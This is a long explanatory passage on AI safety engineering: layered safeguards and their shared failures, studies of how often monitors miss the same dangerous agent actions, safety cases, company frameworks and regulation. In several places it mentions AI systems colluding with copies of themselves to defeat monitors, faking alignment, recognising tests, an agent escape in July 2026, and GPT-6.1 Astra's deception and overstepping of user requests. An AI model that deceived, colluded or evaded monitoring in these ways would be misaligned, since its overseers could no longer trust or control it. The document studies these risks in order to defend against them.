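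The picture shows why several imperfect layers can protect better than one good layer. But the holes are not in random places if one cause made a hole in every slice. IAEA therefore treats the independence of the layers as a key element. In a nuclear plant, a fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, so designers put duplicate safety systems in separate fire zones. Independent layers are not feasible for a few events, such as the sudden failure of the vessel that holds the reactor core, so designers rely on better materials, wider margins and regular inspection instead.

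### Two layers for the twenty groups

In the earlier example of twenty groups a year, a filter that lets 5% of attempts through leaves 0.05 successes a year, five times the limit of 0.01. Suppose the developer adds a second layer that also lets 5% through. If the layers fail independently, 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. That leaves 0.0025 successes a year, a quarter of the limit.

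When several layers fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and they often estimate its probability with the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of each layer's failures whose cause also defeats the other layer. If beta is 0.2 and each layer fails on 5% of attempts, shared causes let through 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of attempts. Each layer also fails independently on 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of attempts, and both do so on the same attempt in 0.04² = 0.16% of cases. In total, 1.16% of attempts get past both layers, or 0.0116 successes a year. The developer misses the limit because the second layer cuts the risk only about fourfold, rather than the twentyfold expected if the layers failed independently.

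| Layers | Share of failures with a common cause | Attempts that get through | Successes per year (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 5% | 0.05 |
| Two | None | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| Two | A tenth | 0.70% | 0.0070 |
| Two | A fifth | 1.16% | 0.0116 |
| Two | Half | 2.56% | 0.0256 |
| Three | A fifth | 1.01% | 0.0101 |

A third layer barely helps, because the shared causes defeat it as well. In this model, 1% of attempts would still get through even with a hundred layers. Reducing the shared fraction from a fifth to a tenth helps more than adding a third layer. The two-layer design meets the limit as long as that fraction stays below about a sixth.

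The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer at once, when in practice the cause may defeat only two out of three. It also requires a value for beta. Reactor engineers can estimate beta from decades of records on pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable records.

Its most serious omission is an attacker who searches for the shared weakness. Unlike an earthquake that happens to disable both cooling systems, a determined group will keep trying until something gets past both layers, and can then reuse it and tell others. If all twenty groups learn of a weakness that reliably defeats both layers, the expected number of successes goes back to one a year, a hundred times the limit, until the developer fixes it. A beta factor measured on ordinary traffic or a fixed set of test questions is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

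### What AI safeguards have in common

Several likely shared causes follow from how companies build and run their models:

- The assistant and its monitor may come from the same base model. Text that misleads one may then mislead the other, and an agent might find it easier to cooperate with a copy of itself.
- Developers may train several layers on the same examples of harmful requests. If the collection has no examples in a certain language or subject, every layer has the same gap.
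- One team may write the rules about what to block, build the classifier and design its tests. A danger that nobody on the team thought of will be missing from all three.
- A release date puts every layer under pressure in the same week, so people may cut short the tests of all of them.
- A theft of the weights defeats all the server-side controls at once.

Layers can also depend on the same people to respond. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* notes that the fences, locks and sensors around nuclear material are not independent layers, since they only detect or delay an intruder and all need guards to respond. Many AI safeguards similarly need someone to respond to an alert. In June 2026, OpenAI's security alert worked, but the on-call staff let the test continue. More detectors alerting the same staff would probably have made little difference.

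### Do alignment techniques fail together?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether methods for making a model itself behave well are likely to fail together. Their first example has ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

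They then assess seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in ability, a model that pretends early in training to share its developers' aims, and AI systems that collude. Another is that judging an answer may be no easier than producing it.

The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. One related technique uses an AI system instead of people to give the ratings, and another uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Both are vulnerable to the same five conditions and to collusion. All three techniques add further training to a conventionally pre-trained model and depend on a person's or another model's ability to judge its answers. Using all three therefore gives a developer far less protection than three techniques with different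 weaknesses would.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. It does not depend on several models staying honest with one another, but a model that had learned deception early might trick it. Of the seven conditions, only dangerous generalisation from safety training defeats both techniques. Scientist AI, the proposed predictor without goals, has few of the listed weaknesses. The main one is that companies may be unwilling to pay for it.

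Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it contains no measurements. Some entries are debatable. For example, they mark one technique in the summary table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing at the same time, such as when one breaks down only at a much higher level of AI ability than the other. The comparison is most useful as a list of questions to ask before counting two techniques as two separate layers.

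### Measured overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on AI agents miss the same dangerous actions. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in a command, and the others were language models acting as judges. Each check reviewed the same 560 actions, such as deleting a company's database, and should have blocked all of them.

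Two judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, this means they shared nearly half of their failures. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Failures overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, so buying a second monitor from another supplier may add little protection.

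Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. The exact figure depends on the pair and on whether a judge's request for human review counts as catching the action or missing it. Changing how these requests were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. A company with nobody available to review them should count them as misses.

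A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the combination. Yang added more rules, which cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the judges would have stopped every newly caught action anyway.

Even an independent layer gives limited protection if it misses too much. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in cloud computing, a subject they did not cover, and an independent layer that misses half of dangerous actions can at best halve the risk. Yang's results show no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges on the main set, but the data are not precise enough to establish independence. On another research team's set of risky programs, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody was trying to evade the checks in these tests.

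Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two small open-weight models from 2023, using automated attackers that had information about which safeguards were in place. On the less cautious model, a classifier of harmful text provided nearly all the protection. It let through 3% of harmful requests by itself, and all seven safeguards together let through 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

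Without that classifier, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of the requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. This was worse than expected from testing each safeguard separately, when only 47% of the requests got past all six. In all four pairs tested, the two safeguards together did no better than the stronger one alone.

Chance may explain some of the gap between the results of the separate tests and those of the assembled system, because the automated attacks do not succeed on the same requests every time. Judging by how well repeated runs agreed, two attacks on the unprotected model would each succeed on about 74% of requests, but both would succeed on the same request only about 67% of the time. Comparing separate tests can therefore make a second layer seem to help even when it does nothing. A developer has to attack the assembled system to find out how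 much protection the layers provide together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that the strength of a layer depends on the attacker. The classifier that let through 3% under one kind of attack let through 19% under another, even though the second attacker had one-thirtieth of the first's search budget. The overlap between layers may also vary with the attacker.

Some of the overlap in what the layers miss comes from the difficulty of the cases as well as from similar design. Some dangerous actions are hard for any checker to recognise, and some harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever protections surround the model. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the calculation. A developer that replaces one of two similar judges with a different method should therefore expect the overlap to shrink but not disappear.

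More layers also refuse more harmless requests. The full stack of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100. Of these, 60 had also been refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, while the other 23 were refused only when the safeguards ran together. Layers that make different mistakes refuse more harmless requests in total, because each refuses some that the others would have allowed.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

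Those 23 refusals are a mild example of a problem that the American sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, so the small failures that occur in every system can combine unexpectedly. Tight coupling means that each event triggers the next too quickly for people to work out what is happening and intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

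If Perrow is right, additional safeguards can make a system more dangerous, because they add parts and connections. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow thought better management could not solve this, because a complex system needs local staff who can improvise, a tightly coupled one needs strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

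Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes these high-reliability organisations as constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure. They rehearse emergencies, keep spare people and equipment, and encourage staff to report mistakes. In a crisis, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, which partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central control.

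The dispute is hard to settle with evidence. A long safe record may be due to luck, and after an accident anyone can say the organisation was not highly reliable. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found enough close calls to favour Perrow's.

AI development has some of the features that worried Perrow. Engineers cannot predict a large model's behaviour from its parts, and the July 2026 escape depended on agents cooperating in a way nobody had planned. Coupling is tight when agents act within seconds or when one update reaches hundreds of millions of users in two days.

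Training is much more loosely coupled than a nuclear reactor. A reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, but a training run can stop for two weeks without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did. Perrow's argument is therefore weaker for training and testing than for agents that run a power company's equipment, where stopping may be dangerous.

AI developers also work under mixed conditions for high reliability. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations every day on equipment that changes slowly, while AI staff get a new model every few months and face pressure from competitors' release dates. OpenAI showed the opposite of a preoccupation with failure in June, when it let a suspicious test continue. Its later rule that staff must pause unless they can show an alert is false comes close to such a preoccupation. AI developers also have an advantage over a carrier's crew because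 they can rehearse a failure thousands of times on copies of a system without endangering anyone.

A developer can adopt the practices of a high-reliability organisation and also reduce complexity and coupling, without deciding which side is right. For example, it can require approval before uploads, give each agent its own services, and remove any layer that catches nothing the others miss.

### Designing and testing the layers

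The most important design rule is to combine different methods. A fixed rule, a limit on outgoing data and a language model are less likely to fail in the same way than three language models are. The fixed controls should cover the actions with the worst consequences, because they still work when an agent has persuaded every language model reviewing its plan that the plan is harmless.

Different people should also be responsible for different layers. The team that tests a classifier should not be the team that wrote its list of forbidden subjects, and the testing team's manager should not lose a bonus if the release is late. At least one layer should act without waiting for on-call staff. If a layer stops working, the developer should restrict the model until that layer works again, as the IAEA's rule implies.

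The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a method in which reviewers specify what could challenge each safety function and how that challenge could arise. A developer can adapt this method to find shared causes of failure before testing a model. They could draw a table with the layers across the top and possible causes down the side, such as a stolen password, an unfamiliar language or a failed log server, then mark each layer that a cause could defeat. A cause that could defeat every layer needs either a new kind of layer or much stronger prevention.

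To measure how much the layers' failures overlap, testers should run every attempt through every layer. A system normally stops checking once one layer blocks a request, which hides what the other layers would have done. Suppose testers make 2,000 varied attempts and each of two layers misses 100 of them. About five attempts should get past both layers if they fail independently, but about 23 should if a fifth of each layer's failures have a shared cause. Those results are easy to tell apart, but with only 200 attempts the expected numbers would be 0.5 and 2.3, too close for testers to tell which case they were in.

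Further tests check the design rules directly:

| Design rule | Test |
|---|---|
| Use different methods | Compare the misses that layers share with the number independence predicts |
| Separate the teams | Have outsiders attack the assembled system without seeing the internal test questions |
| Do not rely on one response team | Plant a dangerous action at night and see what happens if nobody answers the alert |
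| Do not run with a layer missing | Switch off each layer in a test copy and check that the system restricts itself |
| Keep only layers that add something | Remove a layer and count the extra harmful requests that get through and the extra harmless ones that get answers |

The results apply only to the versions tested. In Yang's study, one supplier answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model from the one requested, and in 36 of those batches the recorded model name was the only sign of the change. A developer should therefore log which model version made each decision and repeat the tests whenever a version changes.

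## Deciding whether the measures are sufficient for release

Testing the combined layers of safeguards gives a developer many separate results, such as a refusal rate and the number of hours experts needed to find a jailbreak. The developer can't tell from any one result whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model, so someone has to connect the results to a conclusion about that risk. Companies in several hazardous industries do this by writing a safety case.

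### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and its writers must be able to defend it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adopts a British defence standard that requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" covering one application in one environment. A safety case for a chatbot therefore does not cover the same model used as an agent.

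Suppose a company claims that its coding agent cannot send confidential code to outsiders. The argument is that all outgoing traffic passes through one device, which blocks traffic to all but approved destinations. The evidence is that testers tried several hundred ways to get past the device and failed. One known doubt is that an approved destination might forward the code elsewhere, as OpenAI's package service could have done. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, because the claim fails if the doubt is justified. The company has to remove the doubt, show that it hardly matters, or leave it in the document for whoever approves the release.

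Most safety cases for frontier models use one of three arguments. The first is inability, meaning that the model is too weak to cause the harm. The second is control, meaning that the model is capable of causing the harm but safeguards will prevent it. The third is alignment, meaning that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. Inability is the easiest to show, but that argument stops working as models improve.

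### A worked case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control argument for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The top-level claim is that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

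The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that cover the steps of an attack. Paid testers try to get the model to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The results give a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent. Banning testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

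The developer then converts this time into risk. In the paper's "uplift model", expected annual harm is the number of attempts a year, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long people keep trying, and safeguards reduce it by using up some of that time. If a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success.

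The table condenses the argument. The row in bold carries the most uncertainty.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices following one known route could push the risk above the limit | Experts' reading of capability tests | A route that nobody considered |
| The testers are at least as good as real novices | They have proven skills, large rewards for success and no shares in the company | The requests may not match what novices would ask |
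| The model behaves the same in tests as in use | Models seem unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing | Models have become better at recognising tests |
| **The uplift model does not underestimate the risk** | **Experts' judgement** | **Nobody has measured how many people try or how long they persist** |
| The developer can correct a failure within a month, before the risk passes the limit | Written policies and a simulation | Some attacks take days |
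| The safeguards stay in place | Written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Somebody may steal the weights |

An example with invented figures shows why the fourth row matters most. Suppose twenty novices a year each spend 12 weeks on an attempt, and the developer will accept 0.01 additional successes a year.

| Situation | Chance that each succeeds | Successes per year | Added by the model |
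|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.02 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 5% | 1 | 0.98 |
| Safeguards take up three quarters of the novices' time | 0.14% | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| Same safeguards, but the novices persist for 24 weeks (0.2% would succeed without the model) | 1% | 0.2 | 0.16 |

In the third row, 12 weeks of effort achieve only what 3 weeks would achieve without safeguards, and the developer meets its limit. In the fourth row, the safeguards are the same but the novices are twice as patient, and the added risk is sixteen times the limit.

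The simulation in the fifth row depends on the same guesses. Clymer and colleagues calculated that if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, the risk would take three months to pass the limit, which left time for a correction within one month. More patient or more numerous attackers could shorten this margin. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. They also leave faster attacks as an open question, which is a large gap for hacking because one working exploit may be enough.

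The last row is weaker than it looks, because novices could use weights that someone else had stolen and published. A case for misuse safeguards therefore needs a supporting case about security.

### Does a safety case only confirm what its writers believe?

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, made the best-known objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that when a company asks people to make the case that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to spend their effort trying to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

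The usual example of a safety case that failed is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed the safety case shortly before. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork.

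Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong. Other defenders of the method require writers to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and record each one. They also point out that a company without a safety case has the same bias, but outsiders have no written argument to check for it.

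OpenAI has adopted a version of this remedy for training. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 require a second team member to write an "objection report". This person looks for flaws in the safety case and makes a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI plans to pause every run that relies on that case.

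An objection report helps because it makes someone responsible for finding faults. But its author works for the same company and knows the same release date. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, several crucial claims rest on "expert assessment", and a colleague with the same background may share the experts' assumptions. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against a safety case that only insiders have read. It is a weak reason not to write a safety case at all. Hazard analysis and safety cases work well together if the analysis supplies the list of claims that the case has to support.

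### How three companies decide

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development. Staff report separately on the model's capabilities and its safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject this recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

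The decision depends largely on how leaders interpret the word "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but criticised its sections on safeguards for generally not setting a level of assurance. Without a set level, two groups of leaders could follow the same procedure with the same reports and reach opposite decisions.

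The second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European law. It comes closer to a safety case because OpenAI commits to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the published report needs an update. It also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, since better prompts and tools may reveal more.

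In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. By then, OpenAI already required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, although its written policy did not yet include this requirement.

Google DeepMind tests its models against critical capability levels, with alert thresholds set low enough to give early warning. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, staff write a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review it. Under the 2025 revision of its safety framework, the company also conducts its own review of a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level.

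In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its fixed requirements for each safety level, including its promise to pause training, with regular risk reports, a roadmap and industry-wide recommendations. The risk reports explain how a model's abilities, the likely threats and the protections relate to one another.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests were often still too imprecise to show confidently whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had hoped governments would turn such policies into rules for everyone, but they had not. Some protections planned for the higher levels, such as security against the most capable states, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

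Critics answered that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the reports but told Time magazine that, without fixed triggers, danger might rise gradually and never trigger a response. Anthropic's point about testing is sound, because a threshold that no test can locate is a poor trigger. But a company could respond with wider safety margins and keep its promise to pause. The argument about competitors could justify releasing almost any model, as long as a rival's was slightly more dangerous.

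### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back for instructions.

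This release was stopped because of the model's behaviour, whereas most company thresholds concern ability. Four weeks earlier, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had designated Astra its first model with Critical hacking ability and responded by requiring stronger safeguards. A filter can block a stranger's request for an exploit, but it is much harder to filter out a model's misleading claims about its own work, so here the developer has to correct the model itself.

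The decision is good evidence that safety staff at a frontier developer can stop a commercial product shortly before launch. It is less useful as a precedent, because outsiders cannot see the standard that the model failed to meet. The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, but set no limit on how often it may deceive. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether models already on sale would have passed the same tests. Cancelling the launch also leaves open what staff may do with the model internally. Jain acknowledged this by saying that development has to be safe inside the company too.

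### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

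They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 51%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap in governance is the least excusable, because a company can appoint a risk officer without new science. Only Anthropic documented such a position, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined scored only 28%, which is consistent with how hard these risks are to estimate.

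Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. For loss of control, the frameworks mostly described research that the companies hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

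The scores measure what companies have written, so a company with good practices but a short document scores badly. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and assigning them involves judgement. SaferAI also designed the benchmark. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers. A reader who disagrees with that framework should give the totals less weight. The specific gaps are easier to verify, because anyone can check whether a document names a risk officer. The scores also predate Anthropic's change of February 2026 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

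### What 76 experts expect to work

A framework may contain many measures and still leave out the effective ones. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports how 76 experts judged 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk.

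| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Governance focused on risk | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
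| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The first three stood out both in these ratings and in the experts' preferred combinations. They produce information and do not reduce risk by themselves, but an expert may reasonably rate an audit above a filter because an audit can reveal that the filter does not work.

These figures are expert opinions, and nobody tested how well any of the measures works. The experts assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. These assumptions exclude most of the ways audits fail in practice. Fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry, so the finding that at least 91% considered every measure feasible comes mainly from people who would not have to implement them. The survey also predates the 2026 incidents, which happened during testing, so an assessment before deployment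 would have come too late to prevent them.

### What the law requires, and who checks

Neither European nor Californian law tells a developer how many jailbreaks are too many. Both start from the company's own framework.

A company that signs the EU's code of practice must define in advance what risk it will accept, adopt safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, and withhold any model whose risk is unacceptable. It sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

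California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for extensive internal use. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved. The law does not require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework. This rewards vague writing, because a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to stop 99% of attacks. For instance, OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" seek input from external experts.

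American federal practice is less settled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* recounts that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department then used export controls to force the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so developers and the public cannot tell what standard a model has to meet.

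| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level of protection | Risk must be acceptable by criteria the company sets in advance | Whatever the company's framework promises | None published |
| Outside testing before release | Required, with exceptions | Companies disclose whether it took place | Voluntary access for the government |
| Who can act against a company | European Commission | State attorney general | Commerce Department, through export controls |

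OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework modelled on state laws, with CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, as the main federal institution. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. The institute wants to help develop better practices rather than impose requirements.

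Much of the checking therefore depends on outsiders whom companies choose to admit. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

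The pilot is not yet an independent audit, because OpenAI runs it and could end it. A bank also chooses its auditor, but the law requires it to have one and sets the standards for the audit. AI law could likewise require an audit of whether a developer followed its framework, with a regulator approving the auditors and receiving their full report. An audit against a vague framework would achieve little, so regulators would also have to require commitments specific enough to check.

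### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer who has to approve a release, or judge one afterwards, can ask for the evidence in the middle column for each part of the decision. The last column lists what companies may offer instead. If the evidence in the middle column is missing, the reviewer should treat the claim as unsupported, even though it may be true.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Weak substitute |
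|---|---|---|
| Which model, tools and users does the safety case cover? | Version numbers and permissions that match the product | Results from an earlier version |
| How did the team look for hazards? | A diagram of who controls what, and a list of unsafe commands | Risk categories copied from a law |
| How much risk does the company accept? | A written limit, compared with estimates on pessimistic assumptions | The word "acceptable" |
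| What can the model do without its safeguards? | Tests by skilled people with good tools and no refusals in the way, plus a safety margin | One benchmark score |
| How hard is it to get past all the layers together? | Hours and attempts that paid outsiders needed against the assembled system | A separate score for each layer |
| Does the model behave well when it does not suspect a test? | Monitoring records from real internal work, including every serious alert | Good behaviour in an obvious test |
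| Could somebody steal the weights? | Results of attempts by an outside team, with the type of attacker it imitated | A general security certificate |
| How quickly can the company restrict the model? | Timings from a rehearsal with real traffic | A written plan |
| Who argued against the release? | The objections, the replies, and the name of a person with a veto | Minutes that record agreement |
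| What would reverse the decision? | Measurable conditions, and a named person who watches for them | A promise to keep the matter under review |
| What have outsiders verified? | A report by assessors who could see the raw records and publish their disagreements | A favourable quotation from a partner |
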